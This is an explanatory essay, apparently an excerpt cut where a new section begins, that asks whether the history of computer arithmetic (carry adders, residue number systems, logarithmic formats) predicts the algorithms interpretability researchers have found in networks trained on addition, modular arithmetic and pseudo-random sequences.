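# Can the engineering history of computer arithmetic predict the algorithms neural networks discover?

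## Number formats in hardware and in neural networks

Computer arithmetic is the branch of computer engineering that deals with how machines represent numbers and calculate with them. In the roughly eighty years since the first electronic computers, engineers have found many ways to do even simple operations, such as adding two whole numbers. Mechanistic interpretability, a much younger field, examines the internals of trained neural networks to find out how they arrive at their answers. Arithmetic is a good test case for this work because the right answer is always known and examples are easy to generate.

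Such a network learns to add through training, which adjusts its internal weights until its answers are correct. Because nobody programmed the procedure, researchers have to work out what it is. Some of the procedures they have found resemble designs from the hardware literature. If the resemblance is more than chance, researchers might be able to use an engineering textbook to decide what to look for in a network that nobody has examined yet.

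### Positional notation and the carry

In positional notation, the value of a digit depends on its place. The 3 in 347 stands for three hundreds and the 4 for four tens. In decimal, each place is worth ten times the place to its right, and in binary, twice the place to its right. A column holds only one digit, so when the digits in a decimal column add up to ten or more, each group of ten is carried to the next column as a one.

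When we add 99999 + 1, the units column gives 10, so we write 0 and carry 1. The tens column then holds 9 + 0 + 1, which is also 10, and the carry continues through every column, giving 100000. We can't be sure of the leading digit until we have worked through all the columns to its right. By contrast, 99998 + 1 has no carries and gives 99999, so raising the last digit of the first number from 8 to 9 changes every digit of the answer.

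A ripple-carry adder does this in circuitry. It has one small circuit per column, which takes in two digits and a carry and puts out a sum digit and a new carry for the column on its left. The columns cannot all finish at once, because each may have to wait for the carry from its right. By the usual textbook count, a 32-bit adder of this kind needs up to 65 gate delays (a gate delay is the time one logic gate takes to respond), and the worst case grows in proportion to the number of digits.

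In *Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument* (1946), Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann analyzed how long carries would take in a machine with 40-digit binary words. In the worst case 39 carries follow one another, and they thought it wasteful to allow 39 times as long for the carrying as for adding the digits. But the worst case is rare if the digits are random. A column starts a carry when both its digits are 1, which happens a quarter of the time, and each further column passes the carry on with probability one half. A chain of at least v columns from a given starting place therefore has probability 1/4 × (1/2)^(v−1). From this they proved that the longest chain in an n-digit sum averages no more than log₂ n columns; for 40 digits the average is 4.62. They concluded that a designer should speed up the carries, exploit the rarity of long chains,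 or do both. Carry lookahead is a family of designs that speeds up the carries by working them out ahead of the sum digits.

### Delay, area, power and the choice of format

Adder designers try to reduce the delay along the slowest path, the silicon area and the power used, but these aims conflict. *CircuitVAE* (Song, Swope and colleagues, 2024) describes the ripple-carry adder as the smallest design, but a relatively slow one. Faster adders compute extra carry bits in parallel, which takes more area. The paper's search program scored candidate 64-bit adders by a weighted sum of delay and area. With about two thirds of the weight on area, its best adders typically occupied 449 square micrometres and took 0.465 nanoseconds. With 95 per cent of the weight on delay, they typically occupied 860 square micrometres and took 0.333 nanoseconds. The faster adders computed the same function in about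 28 per cent less time but were nearly twice as large. Designers can also trade speed for lower power. The 32-bit adder in *Fast Bipartitioned Hybrid Adder Utilizing Carry Select and Carry Lookahead Logic* (2024) is slower than the Kogge–Stone adder, a classic fast design, but needs 46.5 per cent less area and 29.3 per cent less power.

Designers also choose the number format. Burks and colleagues preferred binary to decimal mainly because it makes the elementary operations simpler and faster. For example, each step of binary multiplication either adds the multiplicand or adds nothing. Binary also suited their memory tubes and switching circuits, which had two natural states. Ten decimal digits of precision take at least 40 bits if each digit is coded separately, but about 33 in pure binary.

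A number format can make one operation easier and another harder. *Number Systems for Deep Neural Network Architectures* (Alsuhli, Sakellariou and colleagues, 2023) surveys the formats that engineers use in chips for running neural networks. The logarithmic number system, for example, stores the logarithm of a number in place of the number itself. Multiplication then becomes addition, since log(xy) = log x + log y, but adding the original numbers requires an awkward correction term, which designers approximate with a lookup table or a bit shift.

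### Modular arithmetic

Modular arithmetic works like a clock face. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because 9 + 5 = 14 and 14 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 12. Mathematicians write this as 14 ≡ 2 (mod 12) and call 12 the modulus. Replacing numbers with their remainders before adding them doesn't change the final remainder. For example, 17 + 20 = 37, which leaves remainder 1. The remainders of 17 and 20 are 5 and 8, and 5 + 8 = 13 also leaves remainder 1. Multiplication works the same way. A remainder doesn't show how large the original number was, since 2, 14 and 26 all leave remainder 2.

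The last digit of a decimal number is its remainder modulo 10, which is why the units column of a sum never needs a carry from another column. Ordinary adders are modular too. The machine that Burks and colleagues planned dropped any carry out of its leftmost column, so it added modulo 2⁴⁰ if its words are read as whole numbers. They used this to represent negative numbers. In the machine, −1 is the same as 2⁴⁰ − 1, just as going back one hour on a clock is the same as going forward eleven. A residue number system goes further and stores a number only as its remainders for several moduli, with no carries between them.

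### How a transformer receives a number

The transformer is the network architecture behind today's language models. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary, and developers split numbers into tokens in different ways. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists PaLM, the early Llama models and Qwen among the models that use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a separate token for every number of one, two or three digits.

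Whether a model's tokens hold one digit or several changes the problem the network has to solve. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) uses the example 347 + 231. A model with multi-digit tokens has to produce 578 in a single pass through its layers, while a model with single-digit tokens has to produce only the 5 and can leave the 7 and the 8 to later passes.

Carries are still difficult when each digit is its own token, because a language model normally writes from left to right and carries run from right to left. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2025), in *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained*, trained small transformers on sums such as 44444 + 55556. The question takes up twelve tokens (ten digits, a plus sign and an equals sign), and the first answer digit, a 1, depends on a carry that starts in the units column. Such cases are rare in random data. A column passes on an incoming carry when its two digits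 add up to exactly 9, which happens one time in ten with random digits. A carry that starts in the units column and passes through the other four occurs in about one random five-digit sum in 22,000, so the researchers deliberately added rare combinations to their training data.

The model first turns each token into an embedding, a vector of typically several hundred to several thousand numbers. The architecture does not require the embedding of 8 to lie near that of 7, so any such order has to come from training. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that every later component adds its output to this vector. Apart from some rescaling, the vector at a given layer is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all components up to that layer. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

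Two kinds of component add to the stream. At each position in the text, an attention head assigns the available positions weights that sum to 1, then adds a weighted mixture of information from them to the stream. This can bring the tens digits of both numbers being added to the same position. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. It computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the vector in the stream, the W's and b's are learned weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear function; in the original transformer, σ replaces negative values with zero. Each entry of σ(W₁h + b₁) is a neuron. Heads mostly move information between positions, while MLPs mostly transform it. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

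### Probes, ablation and patching

A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read some quantity from a network's activations, the values that its components produce on a given input. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports probes on the embeddings of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, for the numbers below 1,000 that have their own token. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 per cent is perfect, the probe for the remainder modulo 10 scored 99.9, while the probe for the remainder modulo 7 did no better than chance. The first result shows that a probe can read a number's last digit from the embeddings. Both Barez and colleagues and *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) stress that such a result does not show that the network uses the information. The failure at 7 rules out only an encoding simple enough for that kind of probe to detect.

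Researchers test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means replacing its output with zeros or with its average over many inputs, and seeing what the network can no longer do. Quirke and colleagues used averages to find which heads and MLPs, at which positions, their addition models relied on. If accuracy collapses, the network depended on something in that output, though one output may carry several kinds of information. A component may also matter even if ablating it changes nothing, because other components can compensate. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes backup heads, which take over part of a job when the usual head is removed. In one earlier study, they compensated for about 70 per cent of what was lost.

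Ablating only the direction that a probe has found in the activations is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained a new probe after each deletion and found that it recovered the original accuracy in every case checked. For example, if a toy network stores a value twice, as (y, y), erasing the first copy leaves the second intact, and the damage depends only on which copy the later layers use. Jiang then deleted directions until no linear probe could beat chance. This reduced the accuracy of two pretrained models by 71 and 89 per cent in relative terms, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by under 3 per cent.

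Patching is more selective. The researcher runs the network on two inputs and copies an activation from the first run into the second. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of copying one activation from a run about the Eiffel Tower into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model then answers "Paris", that activation was enough to change the answer. For addition, one could copy an activation from a run on 99999 + 1 into a run on 99998 + 1 and see whether the answer moves towards 100000.

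Copying an activation from a run with the right input into a run with the wrong one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying in the opposite direction tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can give different results. If an output needs both of two inputs, restoring one has no effect, but corrupting either breaks the result. If one input is enough, restoring either brings the result back, but corrupting only one has no effect. Carrying involves both situations, since a column sends out a carry if its own digits add up to ten or more, or if they add up to nine and a carry comes in.

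A patching result also holds only for the kind of inputs compared, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of metric and method can change the interpretation. More fundamentally, patching one place at a time generally cannot show whether a component's effect would stay the same if another component changed, as Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan point out in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026). In 171 of 185 runs on three language models, the interaction they were looking for was over ten times more visible (in mean square) when they patched two places together. How much this matters in practice probably varies. On one connection in a well-studied GPT-2 circuit, altering the earlier head changed the later head's effect by a median of only 2.62 per cent.

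### What counts as a match

The engineering history of computer arithmetic may not predict the algorithms that trained networks use well, or at all. Engineers designed arithmetic hardware under limits on delay, area and power, while ordinary training rewards correct predictions and doesn't penalize any of the three. A hardware design can still suggest a hypothesis about a network's mechanism before anyone examines the network.

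Saying that a network works like a particular adder can mean that the two represent numbers the same way, split the task the same way (for instance, into sum digits and carries), or carry out each step the same way, so it helps to specify which. A network that stored numbers as remainders and handled each modulus separately, but added the remainders by turning an angle, would match a residue number system in how it represents numbers and splits the task, but not in how it carries out the steps. A chip would add the remainders with a small adder or a table.

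The levels also call for different evidence. A probe can support a claim about encoding, but only about what can be read out. A claim about the split requires an intervention showing that damage to the supposed carry component disrupts carries and leaves the rest intact. Claims about the steps are the hardest to test. A ripple-carry adder and a lookahead adder produce identical sums and carries, so measuring only those values can't distinguish them. An experiment must also establish the order in which the carries are computed and what each is computed from.

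Engineers have been designing adders for eighty years, so someone who has just worked out a network's algorithm can usually find a design that looks similar. Quirke and colleagues reached their account of five-digit addition after two hypotheses had failed. This is normal in exploratory work and doesn't weaken the account itself, but a resemblance to hardware noticed after such a search is weak evidence that hardware would have predicted the algorithm. Barez and colleagues add that interpretability papers often report the examples where a method works and leave out the failures, so a count of published resemblances will tend to be too high.

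Stating a prediction before the analysis avoids much of this, because the prediction can turn out false. Kadu and colleagues registered two criteria for the size of their effect, then ran 24 new prompts and met both criteria in all eight templates. To test a borrowed design the same way, a researcher could predict that a network passes carries along one column per layer, and so should start to fail once a carry chain has more columns than the network has layers.

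## Remainder arithmetic and networks trained on modular addition

Interpretability researchers had good reason to look for residue number systems in neural networks, because modular addition, the arithmetic task they have studied most closely, is a calculation with remainders.

### Adding with remainders

With the moduli 7 and 13, the number 36 becomes (1, 10), because it leaves remainder 1 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the same way, 47 becomes (5, 8). To add them, we add the first remainders modulo 7, which gives 1 + 5 = 6, and the second remainders modulo 13, which gives 10 + 8 = 18, reduced to 5. The answer is (6, 5), and the only number from 0 to 90 with those remainders is 83.

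The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that, if no two moduli share a factor, each combination of remainders belongs to exactly one number below the product of the moduli, here 7 × 13 = 91. Remainder 6 modulo 7 narrows the answer to the coset 6, 13, 20 and so on up to 90. Remainder 5 modulo 13 narrows it to 5, 18, 31, 44, 57, 70 or 83, and 83 is the only number in both lists. Moduli with a common factor give a smaller range. With moduli 4 and 6, for example, 1 and 13 both have remainders (1, 1), so the remainders can distinguish only 12 numbers rather than 4 × 6 = 24.

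We can turn remainders back into an ordinary number using 78, which has the code (1, 0), and 14, which has the code (0, 1). The pair (6, 5) then gives 6 × 78 + 5 × 14 = 538, which leaves a remainder of 83 when divided by 91.

The idea reached computing in the 1950s. Antonín Svoboda and Miroslav Valach worked on it in Czechoslovakia in the middle of the decade, and *The Residue Number System* (Garner, 1959) set out the arithmetic for American engineers. Garner valued the system because addition, subtraction and multiplication could all take the same time, since no digit depends on a carry from another. In 1967 Szabo and Tanaka collected the research in a book on residue arithmetic and its uses in computers. *Residue Number Systems*, a later overview, notes that the literature of that year already covered the design of digital computers with the components of the time, including magnetic memories.

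The modulo-7 part of a sum depends only on the modulo-7 parts of the two inputs. A chip can therefore give each modulus its own small circuit, or channel, and run all the channels at once. Carries still occur, but only within a channel, so they can't travel far. In *Applying the Residue Number System to Network Inference*, Abdelhamid and Koppula (2017) designed such circuits for running neural networks, using the moduli 127, 129, 255 and 257. The channels were seven to nine bits wide and together could represent numbers up to about 358 million, enough for any 28-bit binary number. In simulation, their multiplier used 1.56 milliwatts, about half the 3.04 milliwatts used by an ordinary 32-bit multiplier at the same speed. Their adder used slightly more power than an ordinary one (1.18 milliwatts against 1.05).

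### Comparison, overflow and division

It is hard to tell whether (1, 10) or (5, 8) is larger, because each pair has the larger remainder in one position and neither position counts for more. Converting both pairs back to ordinary numbers requires multiplying and then dividing by the full 91, which is the kind of wide arithmetic the system is designed to avoid.

Abdelhamid and Koppula used a published shortcut that relies on whether numbers are odd or even. Subtracting our pairs gives (1 − 5, 10 − 8), which wraps to (3, 2), the code for 80. An even number minus an odd number should be odd, but 80 is even, so the subtraction must have gone below zero and wrapped round by 91, which means 36 is the smaller number. Neither remainder alone is enough to determine whether (3, 2) represents an even number, so the circuit has to combine channels that it otherwise keeps separate. In Abdelhamid and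 Koppula's simulation, the comparator ran at 156 megahertz, while their adder ran at 625.

Overflow is hard to detect for the same reason. The sum 60 + 47 is 107, which is too large for the moduli 7 and 13. In remainders, the sum is (4, 8) + (5, 8) = (2, 3), which is a valid code for 16. An ordinary adder can report overflow through the carry out of its leftmost column, but remainder arithmetic has no leftmost column.

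Division works even less well. Suppose we want to halve 15, which has the code (1, 2). Doubling 4 gives 1 modulo 7, and doubling 1 gives 2 modulo 13, so the result is (4, 1), the code for 53. This is correct in modular arithmetic, since twice 53 is 106, which leaves 15 when divided by 91, but it isn't the ordinary quotient, which is 7 with 1 left over.

The textbook *Computer Arithmetic Algorithms, Second Edition* calls division, comparison and sign detection "very complex and slow" in this system and says fractions are inconvenient. For these reasons, designers have not seriously considered the system for general-purpose computers. In 1959, Garner doubted that the system as it then stood would suit such computers, and thought it better suited to a special class of control problems.

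### What to expect in a network

These drawbacks matter little in modular addition. A network that adds modulo 91 never has to compare or divide, and the task requires sums to wrap around at 91, which would be a fault in an ordinary calculator. It was therefore reasonable to hypothesize in advance that such a network would use a residue number system. This hypothesis also gives specific predictions when the modulus is composite, meaning a product of smaller whole numbers.

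The smaller moduli have to divide the task's modulus. For example, 60 + 47 is 16 modulo 91. Modulo 5, 60 and 47 leave remainders of 0 and 2, which add up to 2, but 16 leaves a remainder of 1. Subtracting 91 changes the remainder modulo 5 but not modulo 7 or 13, because 91 is a multiple of both. A network that adds modulo 91 with a residue system should therefore use 7 and 13.

This prediction can be stated in terms of Fourier features. The feature cos(2πfa/91) has frequency f, meaning it goes through f cycles as a runs from 0 to 91. With f = 13, the feature repeats every 7 numbers, so it depends only on the remainder modulo 7. There are 45 distinct frequencies, since f and 91 − f give the same cosine. Three of them (13, 26 and 39) track the remainder modulo 7, and the six multiples of 7 track the remainder modulo 13. The other 36 share no factor with 91 and give every number from 0 to 90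 its own place on a circle. A network built like a residue number system would need at least one frequency for each remainder and none of the 36.

We could also test this by ablation, removing everything with period 7 from such a network. The network should still get the answer right modulo 13, but seven possible answers would remain each time, so accuracy should fall to about one in seven.

A prime modulus such as 113 cannot be split into smaller moduli. Every frequency maps the 113 numbers to 113 different positions, and a residue number system would have only one channel, which would still have to do the full addition modulo 113. For a prime modulus, the hypothesis therefore implies only that the network should show no such split.

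### Addition as rotation

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gave the first detailed account of a network's algorithm for modular addition. The network was a one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 113, which is prime. Each number was a separate token with a one-hot encoding, a list of 113 entries with a 1 in that number's place and 0 everywhere else. This encoding does not indicate that 8 comes after 7. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It first memorized the training pairs. Its accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

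The trained network places numbers on circles. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The embedding represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point that has turned through the angle wa. The attention heads and the MLP then combine the coordinates of a and b according to two school identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

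This adds the two angles. Because 113 steps make a whole number of full turns, the sum wraps around modulo 113 without extra computation. In the last step, the network gives each candidate answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is greatest when c is the correct answer.

One frequency would be enough in principle, but the correct answer would score only slightly higher than some wrong ones. At frequency 14, the correct answer scores 1 and a candidate that is off by 8 scores 0.998. That candidate scores −0.990 at frequency 35, so adding the two scores rules it out. A candidate that is off by 16 scores high at both frequencies (0.994 and 0.961) but scores −0.56 at frequency 52. The main network in the study used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Four others, trained from different random starting points, used three or four each, and the frequencies changed from run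 to run.

The evidence for this account is unusually strong. Nanda and colleagues found ten directions in the MLP's activations, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies. Keeping only these directions halved the network's loss (its average penalty for assigning low probability to correct answers). Removing them raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that comes from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula with only one frequency.

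That last result resembles a residue number system, because each frequency has its own neurons and the results are mostly combined only at the end. In hardware, though, the modulo-7 channel has no information about the remainder modulo 13, and if it is lost, the other channels can't replace it. In this network, each frequency distinguishes all 113 numbers, but it separates some of them by only a small margin. The other frequencies widen that margin.

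Researchers could also have arrived at the circles without knowing any computer arithmetic. A forum post, *Short Remark on the (subjective) mathematical ‘naturalness’*, starts from the one-hot inputs. One list has its 1 at place a, the other at place b, and the output should have its 1 at place a + b. Convolution produces this output, and the Fourier transform turns convolution into a separate multiplication at each frequency, so the Fourier solution is unsurprising to someone who thinks about the inputs this way. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) also gives the circle as the expected arrangement for modular addition, using an identity for complex numbers.

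### Clock and Pizza

Two networks can place numbers on the same circles and still add them differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether networks reliably rediscover known algorithms. They compared two small transformers that added modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one whose attention they fixed so that it always treated both inputs equally. They concluded that the first used the algorithm Nanda and colleagues had described, which they called the Clock, and that the second used a different one, which they called the Pizza.

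The Pizza algorithm takes the average of the two points on the circle. On a twelve-hour clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies towards 2. The midpoint between 12 and 4 also lies towards 2, though nearer the centre. The midpoint between 7 and 9 lies towards 8, on the opposite side. All three pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and all three midpoints lie on the line through 2 and 8. The network therefore only has to find the line that the midpoint is on, without caring which end it is nearer. In symbols, the midpoint is

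cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The second factor gives the direction of the line and the first gives the distance from the centre, with a sign for the side.

The difference depends on which operations the network can do easily. The Clock has to multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Attention can do this because it multiplies information from one token by a weight that depends on others. The Pizza needs only averages and absolute values. An MLP that replaces negative values with zero can compute the absolute value of x by adding the outputs of two neurons, one for x and one for −x.

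The Pizza also has a weakness that the Clock lacks. When two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line and so doesn't identify the answer. On the clock face, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different answers but the same midpoint. With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. The researchers tested this by keeping only one circle in the embeddings. The second network's accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and its errors depended on the difference between the inputs, as the formula implies. With three circles its accuracy was 91.4 per cent, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The first network's accuracy with three circles was 100 per cent. For each isolated circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the second network's scores, and the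 Clock formula about 75 per cent.

Zhong and colleagues also found that changing a network's width or attention strength could abruptly switch it from one algorithm to the other. So a forecast of how a network carries out each step would need to specify the architecture as well as the task. Both networks, however, encoded numbers as angles and combined several frequencies.

### From exact to approximate cosets

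All of these networks were trained on prime moduli, so none could show whether a network would use a residue split when one was available. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) trained MLPs and transformers with one to four layers on prime and composite moduli. They began with the hypothesis described above, that networks trained on a composite modulus would learn the Chinese remainder theorem.

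Early results encouraged the researchers, because frequencies that divide the modulus seemed to appear more often than others. But a network often had only one such frequency, alongside others that matched no coset. One network for modulus 91 had its main groups of neurons at frequencies 35, 25 and 8, with a small group at 42. Frequencies 35 and 42 are multiples of 7, so both track the remainder modulo 13. None of the four tracks the remainder modulo 7, which would require frequency 13, 26 or 39. In a residue number system, the modulo-13 channel alone would leave seven possible answers. The network distinguished between them using frequencies 8 and 25, which share no factor with 91 and which such a system would not use. The researchers also found no meaningful difference in behaviour between the neurons that matched cosets and those that didn't.

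They responded by widening the idea of a coset. With modulus 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats exactly every 6 numbers, so 0, 6, 12 and 18 all get the value 1. Together with the other multiples of 6, they form a coset. With modulus 67, the wave repeats about every 6.09 numbers, so 0 gets 1, 6 gets 0.996, 12 gets 0.982 and 18 gets 0.961. These numbers no longer form a coset, but a neuron that follows the wave responds to them almost equally. The researchers call such a set an approximate coset.

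When the frequency f shares no factor with the modulus n, McCracken and colleagues define a step size d such that f × d leaves remainder 1 when divided by n. For f = 11 and n = 67, d is 61, which is equivalent to a step of 6 backwards. An approximate coset around c consists of c and the numbers within some number of steps of size d in either direction. They model a first-layer neuron's input as the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b, both with the same frequency. The neuron responds most strongly when a and b are both near peaks of their waves, and it raises the scores of an approximate coset of answers. Groups of neurons at other frequencies raise the scores of different sets, and the correct answer is the one that all the groups raise. They call this the approximate Chinese remainder theorem.

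The number of frequencies a network learns depends strongly on its architecture. For moduli from 59 to 66, MLPs with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs learned every possible frequency, about half as many as the modulus. MLPs with an additional hidden layer or a trained embedding learned far fewer. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus in networks trained on moduli from 3 to 4,999.

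A rough argument explains the logarithm. Suppose that a network picks m frequencies at random and gives each candidate answer the sum of m cosines. The correct answer scores m. A wrong answer comes close only if it is near a peak of every wave at once. Each extra frequency makes that much less likely, so the risk per wrong answer shrinks exponentially with m, while the number of wrong answers grows only in proportion to n. To keep the total risk constant, m has to grow with log n. The paper's version of this argument gives the condition

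m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Here ρ is the probability that the choice of frequencies works, and δ is the required margin between the correct answer and every other answer, as a share of the maximum score. For n = 113, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the numerator is 2 ln 113 = 9.455 (because ln 1 = 0) and the denominator is ln(31.4) − 1 = 2.447. Dividing gives 3.86, so four frequencies are enough.

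This agrees well with the three to five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found at the same modulus, but the agreement is a weak test because the result depends on the chosen probability and margin. A probability of 0.95 would require six frequencies, and a margin of 0.156 with the original probability would require five. McCracken and colleagues describe the calculation as a heuristic and say it isn't clear which values best match a real network. The calculation also uses an approximation that is poor away from the peaks, and it assumes that every frequency contributes equally.

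### Discovery or rescue?

It is reasonable to be suspicious when a failed hypothesis is revived in "approximate" form. The researchers may have found something general that the exact theorem obscured, or they may have loosened the theorem until it fit whatever the networks did.

McCracken and colleagues make a serious case for the first view. Their description covers networks that other researchers had thought used different algorithms. When they replaced the neurons of trained networks with fitted waves, accuracy stayed at 100 per cent over a wide range of training settings. They also found that certain frequencies tend not to occur together in the same network. At modulus 91, for example, a network with frequency 2 was less likely to have 1 or 4 as well. They compare this to the rule that the moduli in a residue number system must not share factors, because in both cases overlapping channels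 make it harder to single out one answer.

The preference for exact cosets is the paper's most direct link to the Chinese remainder theorem. In 5,000 networks trained to add modulo 66, which is 2 × 3 × 11, all the architectures preferred frequencies that give exact cosets. The paper calls this strong evidence that networks try to learn something like the theorem. At modulus 91, however, MLPs trained from 100,000 random starting points used each frequency about equally often, with no preference for the multiples of 7 or 13. An appendix also treats this as strong evidence, on the grounds that networks do the same thing for composite moduli as for prime ones. The paper therefore counts both a preference for exact cosets and the lack of one as support for its account, which means the account doesn't predict which will occur.

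The difference may arise because training favors a coset only when it saves neurons. At modulus 66, frequencies 33 and 22 have periods of 2 and 3, so their waves take only two or three values. The researchers found that MLPs with these frequencies fitted the wave model better and used substantially fewer neurons for them. At 91, the shortest exact period is 7. If this explanation is right, the size of the modulus's factors would matter more than the fact that it is composite. Repeating the experiment on moduli such as 62 (2 × 31) and 77 (7 × 11) would help test this.

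The definition is also so permissive that an approximate coset can contain every number, because it allows any number of steps up to n in each direction. The paper has a theorem that neurons respond only on approximate cosets, but the researchers acknowledge in an appendix that any sinusoidal function would satisfy it. The finding that neurons follow waves is well supported, but saying that they respond on approximate cosets only redescribes those waves and adds no evidence about the algorithm.

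The logarithm doesn't connect the networks to residue arithmetic either. A modulus n has at most log₂ n prime factors, so a residue number system also has at most that many channels, but the actual number depends on the factors. A modulus of 720 splits into the coprime factors 16, 9 and 5, while 256 and large primes such as 4,999 don't split. In the trained networks, the number of frequencies rises steadily with n, and McCracken and colleagues say that the choice of modulus seems to have little effect on what a network learns. Their formula depends on n but not on its factors.

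The networks also differ from the hardware in how much information each channel contains. McCracken and colleagues report that a network can solve the task with a single frequency, though this is rare and leaves small margins. In a residue number system with moduli 7 and 13, neither channel is enough to determine the answer by itself.

The approximate theorem is therefore partly a discovery and partly a rescue of the original hypothesis. The discovery is that networks of several kinds add with a few groups of neurons, each using one frequency, and that the number of frequencies grows slowly with the modulus. As a test of the residue number system, the same results are mostly negative. The researchers predicted that a network would use moduli that divide 91, but the networks often used frequencies that don't. They still loosely resemble a residue number system in how they split up the task,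 since several separate calculations each narrow down the answer. The hypothesis was also useful because it gave the researchers a reason to train on composite moduli, and they were open about how they revised it.

### The shape of the representation

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a paper from an overlapping team, changed the account of the steps again by re-examining the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. For each frequency, the team plotted the inputs to all the MLP neurons that used it, for all 3,481 pairs of numbers modulo 59. If the Clock network had already added the angles at this stage, its points should have formed a ring. In both networks the points formed a filled disc, with more than 99 per cent of the variation in two dimensions. Simply adding two points on a circle, as in the Pizza, produces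 this shape.

The exception was an MLP that received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. Its neurons' inputs formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which keeps the positions of a and b separate. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that the shape is a disc if each neuron's two waves start at the same point in their cycle, and a torus if the starting points vary independently. After comparing hundreds of networks, they conclude that the pure Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

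The two teams partly measured different things. Zhong and colleagues compared the networks' outputs and how these responded to small changes in the embeddings, and the two networks do differ on those measures. The later team looked at the inputs to the neurons. Still, researchers have twice in three years revised their account of how a one-layer network adds two numbers, while the finding that it encodes them as angles at a few frequencies has held up. Any claim that such a network's steps resemble those of a particular circuit should therefore be tentative.

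In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) found independent evidence for the sum of two waves. They trained a two-layer transformer on problems such as b = 17, b + 19 = ?, modulo 59, where the network first has to look up the value of b. The inputs to its MLP neurons closely matched a cosine in one number plus a cosine in the other. When they isolated the part that adds, it was correct on 99.94 per cent of pairs. This study and the geometric study both used only the prime modulus 59, so neither can settle whether networks prefer exact cosets.

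### Multiplication and pseudo-random numbers

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the Fourier account of addition to multiplication. Earlier researchers had found that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime used nearly all frequencies, with no sparse set to interpret. The paper attributes this to the method of analysis. Its remedy resembles the logarithmic number system, which turns multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for instance, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, and the exponents are called discrete logarithms. Since, modulo 7, 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, their product is 3⁵, which equals 5. Multiplying directly gives 12, which also leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. Reordering the numbers modulo 113 by their discrete logarithms before looking for waves revealed a small set of frequencies, and the network turned out to be adding exponents.

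An engineer who knew about logarithmic arithmetic might have guessed this. But the method fails for zero, which has no discrete logarithm, and when the modulus is composite, it also fails for any other number that shares a factor with the modulus. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) studies composite moduli, chiefly 165, by training a one-layer transformer on their complete multiplication tables.

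The clearest match with a residue number system comes from a different task. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) studied linear congruential generators, which produce each number from the last by multiplying by a constant, adding another constant and taking the remainder modulo m. For example, the rule "multiply by 5, add 3, take the remainder modulo 16" gives 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, 8 and so on, and repeats only after 16 steps. The remainders of these numbers modulo 4 repeat the cycle 0, 3, 2, 1 every four steps, and their remainders modulo 2 alternate between 0 and 1.

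The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on sequences with m = 2,048. Each number was a single token, but the model's embeddings grouped numbers by their remainders modulo powers of 2, that is, by their last binary digits. To predict the last k binary digits of the next number, the model could copy them from the number 2^k steps back. The moduli 2, 4 and 8 share a factor, so their remainders are not the independent channels that Garner described. But when m has several prime factors, the paper describes the same procedure for each prime separately, which is much closer to the hardware design.

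Networks separate the remainders when they predict pseudo-random sequences, but not reliably when they do modular addition, probably because isolating a remainder helps more in the first task. In a pseudo-random sequence, the remainder for a small modulus repeats long before the whole number does, so a network that isolates it can predict that part of the answer by copying it from earlier in the sequence. In modular addition, a network that isolates the remainder modulo 7 still has to add, and a frequency that doesn't divide the modulus can help a network find the answer just as well.

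## Circular number codes in language models

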